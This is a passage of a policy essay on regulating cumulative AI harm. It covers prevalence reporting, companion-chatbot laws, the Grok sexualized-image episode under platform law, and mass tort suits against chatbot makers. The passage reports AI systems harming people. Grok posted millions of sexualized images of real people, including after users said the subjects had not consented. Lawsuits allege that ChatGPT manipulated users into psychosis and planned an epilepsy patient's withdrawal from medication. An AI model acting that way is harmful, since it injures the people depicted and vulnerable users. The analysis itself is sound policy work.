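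A prevalence trigger would strengthen this incentive. A developer could respond by making its classifier more cautious about flagging users, and could truthfully say that this greatly reduced false alarms. The classifier might then catch only half of real cases but wrongly flag just 0.01 percent of other users. The reported rate would fall from 0.163 to 0.045 percent, and a 0.1 percent trigger would not fire until the true rate reached about 0.18 percent.

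Regulators can't rely on complaints to reveal how often users are harmed. Sharma and colleagues found that users rated conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential more favorably than average. Ratings were above average even when users had apparently adopted false beliefs, presumably because they didn't know the beliefs were false.

Standard methods would make it harder for developers to choose a convenient classifier. Sharma and colleagues have published their prompts and rating scales so that other companies can use them. A regulator could require every developer to use one set of definitions and to report its classifier's error rates on the same test conversations. The regulator would have to keep some of these conversations secret so that developers couldn't tune their classifiers to them.

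Auditors would also need a way to find the cases a classifier misses. In the example above, the classifier misses 70 people per million, so an auditor who read the records of 10,000 unflagged users would expect to find less than one missed case. Planting realistic test conversations among the real ones would work better, because the auditor would know how many the classifier should catch.

If a high rate of harm among users led directly to a fine, developers would have a strong incentive to measure it badly. A legislature could instead fine developers for failing to measure the rate, and let a high rate trigger only an investigation into its cause.

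### Private conversations and open-weight models

To calculate a rate like OpenAI's, a company has to link a person's conversations over a week and label that person as possibly psychotic or suicidal. Publishing only totals hides users' identities from the public, but the company still creates a sensitive record that someone could steal or obtain by court order. Sharma and colleagues avoided some of this risk by analyzing each conversation separately and using software that turns groups of conversations into anonymous summaries. As a result, they couldn't follow one person's decline over several months, which is how some cumulative harm happens.

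Deleting old conversations also protects privacy, but it makes long-term comparisons difficult. A developer that keeps only monthly totals can't apply a better classifier to earlier years. With users' consent, it could keep a small sample of conversations for this purpose, although people who consent may differ from those who don't.

Nobody can monitor an open-weight model that people run on their own computers, so its developer cannot count the cases or the users needed to calculate a rate. A law could put the duty on companies that offer the model through an app or website, since they can see what their customers write. That would still leave out private use, and strict monitoring might push some vulnerable users toward models that nobody monitors. Public health surveys about chatbot use could fill part of this gap.

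### What companion-chatbot laws require

California, Oregon and Washington already require companies to publish or report figures on users in crisis, as counts rather than rates. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) covers companion chatbots, which it defines as systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship. From July 1, 2027, their operators must tell the state's Office of Suicide Prevention each year how many times they referred users to crisis services, and describe their protocols for handling suicidal thoughts. The office will post this information online.

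The California act also requires operators to use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation". But it limits the report to the listed items, so an operator that measures the rate of suicidal thoughts among its users cannot include that rate.

Officials would have learned more under an earlier version of the bill. According to the California Legislature's analysis, that version called for yearly counts of how often an operator detected suicidal thoughts in users and how often its chatbot raised the subject. The second count would have come much closer to measuring the model's own contribution. The earlier version also required regular independent audits, which the enacted law doesn't.

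Oregon's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) requires a similar annual public report of the number of referrals. Washington's HB 2225 requires operators to disclose the same number on their websites, according to Gluck's *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (2026). Both laws take effect on January 1, 2027. Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026) describes New York's law as requiring detection protocols, disclosures and crisis referrals, but doesn't mention a reporting duty. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* counts twelve states that passed companion-chatbot laws in 2026, so other reporting rules may follow different models.

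Referral counts are a poor substitute for a rate. An app with 2,000 referrals among 100,000 users may have a much more serious problem than one with 20,000 referrals among 10 million. Counts can also mislead because one user can receive fifty referrals, and a company that starts showing a hotline number more readily will seem to have more users in crisis. Referral systems should flag people generously, since showing a hotline number to someone who doesn't need it does little harm, but measurement has to be accurate, which is a reason to keep the two systems separate. A legislature could improve the reports at little expense by also requiring the number of active users, the number of different people referred, and the share of referrals that reviewers judged correct.

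The definitions also affect which companies have to report. Gluck notes that California's and Washington's broad wording may cover general-purpose assistants. Oregon's law covers only systems designed to simulate a relationship by remembering the user, asking unprompted emotional questions and sustaining a personal dialogue. ChatGPT might therefore have to report in California but not in Oregon.

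Another California bill, described by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, would set a cumulative trigger for each user. If a chatbot detected two "credible crisis expressions" from the same person within 72 hours, it would have to stop responding until a human moderator had reviewed the second one. Requiring two flags would remove some false alarms, but probably fewer than it seems, because a classifier that mistakes a person's dark humor for a crisis once is likely to do so again.

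## The Grok image episode and the overlap with platform law

In January 2026, users asked Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company xAI, to undress people in photographs. Grok posted the sexualized images publicly on X, the social network xAI also owns, so people could count them without access to private conversations. Regulators in several countries opened cases within weeks, mostly under laws on online platforms. Opponents of cumulative thresholds can therefore cite the episode as evidence that frontier AI law doesn't need to count this kind of harm.

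### The feature and X's restrictions

On December 29, 2025, X gave users a feature for altering real photos with Grok, according to Newswav's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*. A user could reply to a stranger's photo with a short request, and Grok's public account would post the altered picture underneath. Requests surged on December 31, after Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. The New York Times investigation *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) found that Grok's account posted more than 4.4 million images of all kinds from December 31 to January 8, up from 311,762 in the previous nine days.

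On January 8 (January 9 in some reports), X limited image creation by Grok's account to paying users. On January 14, it stopped the account from showing real people in revealing clothing for any user. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026), an update from a European nonprofit, found that images of people in minimal attire fell from about half of Grok's output on X to below 10 percent by January 13 and 14. Most of that drop therefore seems to have come before the second restriction.

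Neither restriction applied to Grok's separate app and website. AI Forensics found that users could still make far more explicit images there than on X, including full nudity and sexual acts.

### Four estimates of the scale

For *Grok Unleashed*, the first AI Forensics report, Bouchaud (2026) used an AI model to classify 20,000 of Grok's images. Bloomberg's *Musk's Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reported that Genevieve Oh, a deepfake researcher, had analyzed the images Grok's account posted over 24 hours. Conger and colleagues ran two AI models on 525,000 images, one to find women and one to judge whether the image was sexual, and checked a selection by hand. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit, classified a random sample of 20,000 images and extrapolated the results to all 4.6 million from the period.

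| Estimate | Period | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | December 25 to January 1 | People in minimal attire | 53% of sample |
| Oh | 24 hours, January 5 to 6 | Sexually suggestive or undressing images | 6,700 an hour |
| Conger and colleagues | December 31 to January 8 | Sexualized images of women | At least 1.8 million |
| CCDH | December 29 to January 8 | Sexualized images of anyone | About 3 million |

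Oh's figure of 6,700 images an hour looks like a peak rate, yet it is lower than the round-the-clock averages implied by the Times total (about 8,300 an hour) and CCDH's (about 11,400). Oh may have used a narrower definition. Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* mistakenly gave 6,700 as the total for the whole day, which is 24 times too low.

The CCDH and Times totals are closer than they look. CCDH's total included men and children, and Newswav reports that just under 2 million of the images in it showed women, which is not far from the Times figure. Sampling error explains little of the remaining gap, because a random sample of 20,000 images estimates a 65 percent share to within about 0.7 percentage points. Sampling error matters more for rare images. CCDH found 101 sexualized images of children in its sample and extrapolated to about 23,000, but with so few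 cases the true number could plausibly be between 19,000 and 28,000.

None of the totals measures how many images were made without consent. CCDH did not assess consent, according to Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok’s Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days*, and its definition included swimwear. Bouchaud offers a hint about consent, finding that 97.5 percent of the replies in which users summoned Grok were to somebody else's post. But that figure covers ordinary questions to Grok as well as image requests, and the author of a post may not be the person in the photo.

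Despite these doubts, the objection that cumulative harm can't be measured is weak here. Even if nine tenths of the images in the lowest total were consensual, the remaining 180,000 would pass a threshold of 100,000. Attribution is also much easier than for suicide, because Grok made every image and posted it under its own name. Some users might have gone elsewhere if Grok had refused, but the other leading sites for such images averaged only 79 images an hour combined, according to TechSpot.

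### Why no frontier threshold applied

SB 53 was in force for nearly all of the surge and probably covered xAI as a company, but the images fell far short of its definition of catastrophic risk.

The first reason the law excluded the images is that the victims mainly suffered humiliation, distress and loss of privacy, not physical injury or financial loss. If the law had valued the harm from each of 3 million images at just $334, the total would have exceeded $1 billion. Treating a person's likeness as intangible property would not establish a financial loss for most victims, because only 6 percent of the images in Bouchaud's sample showed public figures and most other people's likenesses have no market value to lose. A lawyer might still argue for that treatment, since Californians can sue for at least $750 when somebody uses their likeness commercially without permission.

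The list of conduct was a separate obstacle, because making a sexual image is not murder, assault, extortion or theft. If somebody used an image for blackmail, the extortion would be that person's act, not the model's. One could still argue that Grok acted without meaningful human oversight, since it posted the images without anyone at X approving them.

The single-incident clause probably mattered least. The episode happened through one feature and one account within about two weeks, and one change by the developer could have prevented most of it, so a court could plausibly have called it one incident. Grouping the images by user would have given a very different answer, because 8,500 people requested the 20,000 images in Bouchaud's sample, about 2.4 each. But even without the clause, SB 53 would not have covered the episode, because the images involved neither the kind of harm it counts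 nor the conduct it lists.

The model might also have been below SB 53's threshold of 10^26 training operations. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* identifies the image generator paired with Grok as a separate xAI model, Aurora. Image models usually take much less computing power to train than the largest language models.

The images would have been left out of even the ARCH Act's yearly count, because it doesn't include humiliation or loss of privacy either. The EU's AI Act comes closer to covering them, since a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights can be a serious incident. To include such harm, a drafter would need a new unit, preferably the number of people depicted, since one user could make hundreds of images of the same woman. None of the four estimates counted the people depicted.

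### How the Digital Services Act uses scale

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) puts its heaviest duties on online platforms with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. X had 112 million when the European Commission designated it as one of these platforms in April 2023, according to Nairametrics' *EU launches new investigation into X over sexual deepfakes* (2026).

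Once a platform passes the user threshold, the act requires it to assess and reduce "systemic risks", which include the spread of illegal content, gender-based violence and serious damage to physical or mental well-being. The platform must weigh how severe and how probable each risk is, but the act sets no minimum level of harm, such as a number of victims, for a risk to count as systemic. The platform must assess these risks every year, and again before it releases a feature likely to have a critical impact on them.

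The Commission has to show that X's assessment or its precautions were inadequate. It doesn't have to meet a harm threshold like SB 53's, so it doesn't need to choose between the figures of 1.8 million and 3 million images or decide how many incidents they make up.

The drawback of having no numerical trigger is vagueness, which X seems to have exploited. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, found that X had produced three annual risk reports and that none of them assessed Grok, although X had built the chatbot into its service. In one report, X classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". A numerical trigger would have been harder to overlook. At the average rate implied by CCDH's estimate, Grok would have reached a threshold of 10,000 sexualized images in under an hour.

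A user threshold also creates an abrupt cutoff. A site that only digitally undresses people in photographs is exempt from the systemic-risk duties if it has fewer than 45 million EU users, even if every image on it is abusive.

### What regulators and legislators did

The Commission opened its case against X on January 26, 2026, to examine whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok, and whether it should have sent the Commission a separate risk report first. El Español's *Bruselas lanza otro expediente sancionador contra X por las imágenes sexualizadas* (2026) reported that the Commission considered X's restrictions insufficient and could fine the company up to 6 percent of its turnover. Vergnolle still treated the case as undecided on December 3. The €120 million fine that the Commission imposed on X in December 2025 was for misleading verification badges, poor advertising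 transparency and restricted data access, and did not concern Grok.

Britain's Online Safety Act requires services that let users share content to assess the risk of illegal material and take proportionate steps against it. Ofcom, which enforces the Act, contacted X on January 5 and opened an investigation on January 12. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) records that Ofcom narrowed the case to illegal content on October 14, after X fixed a fault in its age checks. The case was still open, and Ofcom had not issued a provisional finding of a breach. Ofcom can fine a company £18 million or 10 percent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and in the most serious cases ask a court to block a site. Also on October 14, The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cited a Reuters finding that Grok had still made sexualized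 images when users said the subjects hadn't consented.

American states acted under existing laws on sexual deepfakes, child abuse material and unfair business practices. California's attorney general began investigating xAI on January 14 and two days later ordered the company to stop making and distributing the images. Thirty-five attorneys general jointly wrote to xAI on January 23 to demand stronger protections.

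The federal Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of people without their consent, including realistic AI fakes. It also requires platforms to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person depicted. Both provisions apply to a single image, so the act needs no counting rule. But the removal duty began only on May 19, 2026, more than four months after the surge. The act also defines intimate images mainly by nudity and sexual conduct, which probably leaves out most pictures of people in bikinis.

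The EU went further and banned AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent or child sexual abuse material. The ban is part of an amendment to the AI Act that has been in force since July, and it applies from December 2, 2026. The Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026) explains that it covers systems made for this purpose and systems sold without reasonable safety measures to prevent it. The second category is the relevant one for a general chatbot like Grok. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). The Commission's guidelines were still a draft when the ban began to apply, so developers couldn't be sure how the ban would treat a picture of someone in a bikini.

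The table compares how these laws treat images that Grok posts on X and images that a user makes privately in the Grok app.

| Law | Amount of harm required | Posted on X | Made privately in the app |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion | No | No |
| Digital Services Act | None | Yes | Probably not |
| Online Safety Act | None | Yes, if illegal | Only age checks for pornography |
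| Take It Down Act | One image | Yes, if intimate | Not until somebody publishes it |
| EU ban | None | Yes, if intimate | Yes, if intimate |

### The case for leaving it to platform law

The objection to including such harm in a frontier law is that the developer would face two regulators, two sets of reports and perhaps two fines for the same images. The Grok episode supports this objection. Ofcom was questioning X three days before the first restriction. Neither Ofcom nor the Commission had to prove a minimum amount of harm before opening a case. And the DSA already required an assessment of the danger before release, which is probably what a frontier law would have added.

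But by early December, neither regulator had announced a decision in its Grok case. X restricted the feature during a public outcry, and Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok on January 10 and 11, so it's hard to tell how much credit platform regulators deserve for the restriction. The advance assessment was the part of the DSA that could have prevented the surge, and it failed.

People who followed the case closely disagree about the remedy. Vergnolle doubts that new rules are better than vigorously enforcing the old ones. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped design the ban, said the Commission had lacked tools and perhaps determination, according to Entrevue's *Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). He wanted to ban the technology instead of "reprimanding platforms".

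UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect* supports Vergnolle's view. It reported that on the ban's first day, nine of the ten most popular undressing sites in the EU were still accessible, and Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not yet appointed regulators to enforce the AI Act. A frontier threshold would have had the same problem, since a company that left Grok out of three risk reports might well have left it out of another.

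### Harm without a platform

The reply to the objection is that platform law worked as well as it did because Grok published its output on a very large social network owned by the same company. On February 3, Ofcom (2026) explained that the Online Safety Act doesn't cover a chatbot if users can interact only with the chatbot, it doesn't search multiple websites or databases, and it can't generate pornography. Even when the act covers a chatbot, it generally doesn't cover images made without an internet search unless they are pornographic or other users can see them. Ofcom therefore said it couldn't investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok service, although it could consider whether that service kept children away from pornography.

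The DSA has a similar gap. The standalone Grok chatbot probably isn't a platform under the act, which defines a platform as a service that spreads users' content to the public, because its chats are private. Even if it counted as one, it might not reach the threshold of 45 million EU users. Vergnolle cites an estimate of 83.5 million monthly Grok users worldwide in late 2025, and more than half of them would have to live in the EU.

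Open-weight models are even harder to regulate. Someone can download an image model, remove its filters and make pictures at home. If that person posts a picture, platform law places duties on the site that hosts it, not on the model's developer. The EU ban can apply to free and open-source systems, but a developer that publishes only weights could argue that it released a model and not a finished system. The ban's rule on using such systems also exempts people acting privately, though they may be committing a crime under national law. In Britain, for example, creating or requesting an intimate image of someone without consent has been an offense since February 6, 2026.

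Data protection law fills part of the gap. On February 3, Britain's Information Commissioner opened an investigation into X and xAI, covering how xAI developed and released Grok. This law can apply to a developer whether or not a platform is involved, but it addresses the misuse of personal data, not the total harm a model does.

The Grok episode is therefore close to the strongest possible case for the objection. The 60,000 frauds would be much harder to catch under platform law, because criminals can commit them through phone calls and private emails. The injuries of 60 people whom a chatbot encourages to harm themselves would also be much harder to catch, because the conversations are private. It seems reasonable to leave public image abuse on large networks mainly to platform regulators, but not to assume that they can deal with every harm that builds up across users.

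### Drafting around the overlap

To avoid regulating the same harm twice, a legislature could exclude from a cumulative threshold any harm that platform law already covers. This is simple for developers, but it can leave the remaining harm below the threshold. Suppose a model makes 900,000 abusive images on a social network and 200,000 in its own app, and the frontier law applies above 1 million. If the law excludes the network's images, the remaining 200,000 fall far below the threshold, even though the same missing safeguard caused all 1.1 million. A better rule would count all the harm and excuse the developer only from duties it already owes under platform law.

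Under deference, the frontier law would still cover the harm, but its regulator would wait while another regulator acts. SB 53 allows a limited form of this: the Office of Emergency Services can let developers meet the law's incident-reporting duty by following an equivalent federal rule. For investigations, the law would need to specify when the waiting ends. If a frontier regulator had deferred to Ofcom from January 12 with no end date, it could still have been waiting in December. A drafter could end the wait after six months without a decision, or as soon as the other regulator says it lacks the necessary power. Under the second condition, a frontier regulator could have taken up the standalone Grok service on February 3.

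With a shared report, the developer would file one set of figures for all relevant regulators. For Grok, the report might list the number of images per week, the estimated share that were sexual, the number of people depicted and the changes xAI had made, with separate figures for X, the app and outside customers. Regulators would see the full total, and the company would not have to prepare several versions. However, a developer will be less candid with an emergency office if the same report goes to a regulator that can fine it 10 percent of its revenue. The law could bar regulators from using the report itself as evidence for a fine but still let them demand the underlying records.

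A shared report and deference would work well together, because a regulator could collect figures from the first week without first deciding who will impose a penalty. They would also help with a model like Grok that reaches users both directly and through a platform, since the platform's regulator would otherwise see only part of the harm.

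## Mass torts and consumer product reporting

People can sue the maker of a product that injures them, whether or not a platform spreads the harm. When one product injures thousands of people separately, lawyers call their claims a mass tort. American courts have handled claims over asbestos, opioids and now social media this way. Mass torts need no minimum number of victims, so an opponent of cumulative thresholds can argue that mass torts already deal with the 60 users who harm themselves, and perhaps with the 60,000 frauds.

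### Thousands of cases and a few trials

In multidistrict litigation, a panel of federal judges can send similar lawsuits from around the country to one judge, who supervises the exchange of evidence and decides the legal questions the cases share. Unlike in a class action, each plaintiff keeps a separate case and has to prove a separate injury unless the case settles. California has a similar procedure for its own courts.

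No court could hold thousands of trials, so the judge and lawyers pick a few test cases, known as bellwethers. The verdicts don't bind other plaintiffs, but they give both sides an idea of what juries think the claims are worth, and a general settlement often follows.

The social media litigation is at this stage. Young people accuse Meta, YouTube, TikTok and Snap of designing addictive platforms that caused depression, anxiety and eating disorders. Cyprus Mail's *Social media giants face thousands of US lawsuits* (2026) reported more than 3,300 of these suits in California's state courts. Morris's *Meta reportedly paid 2 teens a combined $7 million* cited Bloomberg's count of about 9,800 cases in all courts, including some 2,000 from school districts.

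By December 2026, apparently only one young person's case had reached a verdict. In March, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent toward a 20-year-old woman named Kaley and awarded her $6 million. Jurors assigned 70 percent of the responsibility to Meta and 30 percent to YouTube (Duffy, *Meta and YouTube found liable in social media addiction trial*, 2026). In June, the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026), and both companies have appealed. Two later test cases ended before trial. In the case after those, two teenagers settled with all four defendants, the last on November 2 (Reuters, *Snap settles with two teens during trial*, 2026).

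According to Morris, Meta paid those two teenagers a combined $7 million and other settlements ranged from $2 million to $2.5 million, although the figures come from anonymous sources. At $2 million each, the roughly 7,800 cases from plaintiffs other than school districts would cost the companies almost $16 billion. Damages therefore add up across victims without any counting rule. They rise with each case, whereas under the ARCH Act they would jump at the hundredth death.

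### Whether a product can cause harm, and whether it did

Plaintiffs in a mass tort usually have to prove both general causation, that the product can cause this kind of harm, and specific causation, that it caused their own harm. A study of a large population can establish general causation without establishing that the product harmed any particular plaintiff.

Suppose 100 people in a group of chatbot users would have died by suicide in a given year even without the chatbot. The table shows the chance that the chatbot caused any one death, if statistics are the only evidence.

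| Deaths among users | Deaths the chatbot caused | Chance that it caused a given death |
|---|---|---|
| 130 | 30 | 23% |
| 200 | 100 | 50% |
| 250 | 150 | 60% |

A civil plaintiff has to show that the product more likely than not caused the harm, so some American courts ask whether it more than doubled the risk. If 100 of a chatbot's users would have died without it and 130 die, every family would lose, although the chatbot caused 30 of the deaths. If 250 die, every family could win, although 100 of the victims would have died anyway. The largest developer's users have an expected 108,000 suicides a year, so plaintiffs would meet the test only if its model caused more than 108,000 additional deaths.

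Evidence about the individual can improve a plaintiff's odds. Meta blamed Kaley's turbulent home life and pointed out that none of her therapists had identified social media as the cause. But Hindustan Times' *Jury finds Meta and Google liable in social media addiction trial* explains that her lawyers only had to prove that the companies' negligence was a "substantial factor" in her harm. That standard also suits chatbot cases, since a suicide rarely has a single cause. A conversation log can show much more about the product's part in a suicide than a record of hours spent on Instagram can.

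Sometimes a victim knows which product caused the harm but not which company made it. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), a woman with cancer sued makers of DES, a drug her mother had taken during pregnancy. About 200 companies had made DES, and she couldn't identify the one that made her mother's pills. The California Supreme Court let her sue companies that together had supplied a substantial share of the market. Each would owe a share of her damages equal to its share of the market, unless it proved it couldn't have made those pills.

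Market-share liability could help victims of fraud, who can't tell which model a criminal used. If three companies supplied 50, 30 and 20 percent of the voice-cloning market, they would owe $10,000, $6,000 and $4,000 to a victim who lost $20,000. But DES was the same drug whoever made it, while AI models have different safeguards. A developer that blocks nearly all fraudulent requests would owe as much per customer as one that blocks none. A fraud victim also may not know that the criminal used AI at all, whereas the woman in *Sindell* could connect her cancer to DES. Many states reject market-share liability even for drugs, so a court is unlikely to extend it to AI without a statute.

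### Opioids and public nuisance

In the opioid litigation, states, cities, counties and tribes sued drug makers, distributors and pharmacies to make them pay for the total harm from an epidemic of addiction and overdoses. Dan Polster, a federal judge in Ohio, took charge of the federal cases in December 2017 and eventually oversaw more than 3,000.

An addicted person who sued would have had to explain who prescribed the pills, why they kept taking them and whether later heroin use did the damage. The governments argued instead that the companies had created a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with a right the whole public shares, such as public health. This let a county rely on the harm to its whole population without proving which company's pills had addicted which resident. The usual remedy is abatement, which in these cases meant money for treatment and prevention.

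Population data made this argument possible. Federal law already required companies to report their opioid shipments, and the governments' lawyers compared these records with overdose deaths and public spending. In a trial brought by Lake and Trumbull counties in Ohio, they showed that pharmacies had dispensed about 80 million pain pills in Trumbull County in five years, or roughly 400 per resident. The figure is good evidence that the pharmacies should have noticed a problem, though it doesn't prove that any particular prescription was improper.

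Most of the companies settled. Three distributors and Johnson & Johnson agreed to pay up to $26 billion, three pharmacy chains about $13.8 billion, and Purdue Pharma and its owners, the Sackler family, up to $7.4 billion. With other settlements, the total exceeds $50 billion, much of it to be paid over more than a decade.

Some state supreme courts have rejected this use of public nuisance law. In 2021 the Oklahoma Supreme Court overturned a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson. It held that the state's nuisance law did not cover making, marketing and selling lawful products, partly because the company had no control over its pills after selling them. In December 2024 the Ohio Supreme Court ruled that the state's product liability statute had abolished public nuisance claims over the sale of products. That removed the basis for the $650 million that Polster had ordered CVS, Walgreens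 and Walmart to pay Lake and Trumbull counties.

The Ohio court was interpreting a statute, so its ruling carries little weight in states with different statutes. The Oklahoma court's reasoning is easier for other courts to adopt, but it fits AI less well, because a company that runs a model on its own servers can change it for every user within hours and so keeps the control Johnson & Johnson lacked. The argument about lack of control is stronger for the developer of an open-weight model, who can't recall the weights. A legislature that wants its attorney general to be able to sue over the total harm from AI can avoid this dispute by creating the claim by statute.

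### The lawsuits over ChatGPT

Litigation over chatbots is several years behind. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case about a 14-year-old who died by suicide, a federal judge in Florida ruled in May 2025 that claims about a chatbot app's design could proceed as product liability claims. Cases against OpenAI have multiplied since then. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes eight complaints from state attorneys general and five from private plaintiffs, all within one week in October 2026.

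The states allege that OpenAI failed to protect vulnerable users, including children and the elderly, according to PYMNTS's *Eight States Bring Parallel Lawsuits Against OpenAI Over Safety Issues*. Tech Justice Law (2026), a legal group, brought three of the private suits. One concerns a 15-year-old who died by suicide. The plaintiffs in the other two blame their psychosis on months of manipulation by ChatGPT, according to IT-Online's *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (2026). Other families have sued over violence by users, including a murder in Connecticut and a mass shooting at Florida State University. None of the cases against OpenAI appears to have reached a verdict by December 2026.

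The table compares these cases with the two older mass torts.

| | Opioids | Social media | Chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record of exposure | Pills shipped | Time and activity on the app | Conversation logs |
| Does more use mean more danger? | Generally | Disputed | Depends on the conversation |
| What comes between product and harm? | Prescriptions, users' choices, illegal sales | Users' choices, other people's posts | Users' choices, other people's crimes |
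| Can the company change it after release? | Hardly | Yes | Yes, unless the weights are open |

The comparison is strongest for suicide and psychosis, where many people allege similar injuries from similar chatbot behavior and the company has most of the evidence. Plaintiffs may have an advantage over those suing social media companies. The jurors in Kaley's case had to ignore the posts and videos she saw, because Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act shields platforms from liability for what users post. A chatbot writes its own replies, so that defense looks weaker for OpenAI.

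Population data is much harder to use when the product is a general-purpose model. A court could not infer harm from 400 conversations per resident the way it might from 400 pills per resident. Plaintiffs would need to know how many conversations encouraged suicide or helped plan a fraud, and usually only the developer can calculate that.

A user's own acts can also weaken a claim against the developer. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in 2025. OpenAI blamed his "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT, as Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* reports. Courts traditionally treated suicide as an independent act that broke the chain of causation, with exceptions. In most states a jury can also reduce damages for a victim's carelessness. Blaming the user is less persuasive if the chatbot influenced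 their state of mind, just as blaming people for taking too many pills is less persuasive once they are addicted.

The developer is further removed from the harm when a third-party criminal uses its model. In a fraud, for example, the criminal decides to steal, chooses the victim and takes the money. Opioid companies also blamed illegal dealers, but the number of pills alone suggested that some were being diverted. An AI company may see only a thousand polite letters to pensioners, with nothing to suggest fraud.

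Unlike pills, models also change. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* describes the death of Bowen Wan, an engineer with epilepsy. Her parents allege that GPT-4o planned a 25-day schedule for stopping her seizure medication. OpenAI removed the model from its consumer app the day after she died, and a spokesperson responding to the suit noted that the model had been discontinued. Her parents can still sue, but a verdict about GPT-4o won't necessarily settle whether its successors are defective. Unless the company preserves the old weights and settings, nobody can rerun the conversation to test what went wrong.

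### What a developer has to foresee

A developer can predict that some customers will try to clone voices with its model, even if it can't predict who will do it, whose voice they will clone or when. Critics of cumulative thresholds object that developers can't foresee what millions of strangers will do with a model, but this objection applies only to individual acts, not to their total. Insurers similarly set premiums without knowing which houses will burn down that year.

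In negligence cases, courts mostly consider whether a type of harm was foreseeable. A shop that leaves its floor wet can be liable even though it didn't know who would slip. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) explain in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* that courts increasingly let someone else's crime break the chain of causation only if the defendant could not have foreseen it. AI companies' own warnings about misuse make it harder for them to call misuse unforeseeable. But judges have a lot of discretion, and some have protected gun makers from liability even for crimes that were easy to foresee.

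The Florida State case shows why it matters how specifically OpenAI had to foresee the harm. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports OpenAI's argument that it couldn't have known what the shooter planned and had no duty to warn anyone. That is a reasonable defense to a claim that OpenAI should have called the police, because that claim depends on what this user revealed. It is a much weaker defense to a claim that ChatGPT should have refused to help plan a shooting, because OpenAI only had to foresee that somebody would ask for such help.

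Even if a developer could not have foreseen the first injury, complaints can put it on notice before the next one. Courts let plaintiffs use earlier incidents to prove that a company knew of a danger, as long as the incidents are substantially similar. This tort rule groups incidents more loosely than by product version, so a complaint about GPT-4o could put OpenAI on notice about a later model that behaves the same way.

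Suppose a developer receives one complaint a month that its chatbot told someone to stop taking prescribed medicine. The developer might dismiss the first as a fluke, but after a year it can't plausibly say that a thirteenth case was unforeseeable. Twelve complaints still don't prove that the developer was careless. OpenAI has said that more than 300 million people ask ChatGPT about health every week, so twelve complaints would be one for every 25 million of them. A jury would have to decide whether the developer investigated and whether a reasonable safeguard would have prevented the harm.

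Ramakrishnan wants courts to adapt negligence law to foundation models (general-purpose models that companies build many products on). His changes would make some of these cases easier for plaintiffs. He would let people recover for financial or emotional injury if a model behaved much like a human committing a serious wrong. He also proposes a "malfunction doctrine". Under it, a plaintiff could go to a jury without further proof that the developer was careless if the model did something close to an intentional tort or crime, or clearly fell short of the safety people can legitimately expect.

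These changes would help victims of frauds that AI agents carry out on their own, because the model itself commits the theft. They would help victims of frauds directed by people much less, because a model that writes a persuasive letter for a fraudster hasn't malfunctioned. Both groups would still have to trace their losses to a particular developer's model to recover them.

### Two American laws that count claims

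Two federal reporting systems turn scattered complaints into a record that a regulator can use. Section 37 of the Consumer Product Safety Act requires a manufacturer to report to the Consumer Product Safety Commission when three lawsuits over the same product model end in a settlement or a judgment for the plaintiff within the same two-year period. Each suit must concern a death or grievous bodily injury. The report is due within 30 days of the third settlement or judgment, and each later one in that period requires another report.

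The manufacturer doesn't have to decide whether its product caused the injuries, because *16 C.F.R. Part 1116*, the Consumer Product Safety Commission's regulation interpreting the law, makes its opinion of the allegations irrelevant to the duty to report. The report isn't an admission of liability, and the company can deny that its product was responsible. It also doesn't have to disclose what it paid. The Commission regards Section 37 as a "safety net" for hazards that companies should have reported earlier under Section 15, which requires them to judge how dangerous a product is.

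The regulation also counts several lawsuits from one incident as a single lawsuit. If a heater explodes and injures ten people, their ten suits don't require a report, but suits over three fires in three homes can. SB 53's single-incident clause does the reverse, adding together ten injuries from one explosion but not injuries from three separate fires. Section 37, like DORA's recurrence rule, treats repetition as a warning sign.

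Section 37's counting window is less sensible. The periods are fixed, and the current one ends on December 31, 2026. A manufacturer that settles two suits that day and two more the next does not have to report, despite settling four in two days. A company could delay a settlement to avoid reporting. It could also settle before the victim sues, because Section 37 counts only cases filed in court.

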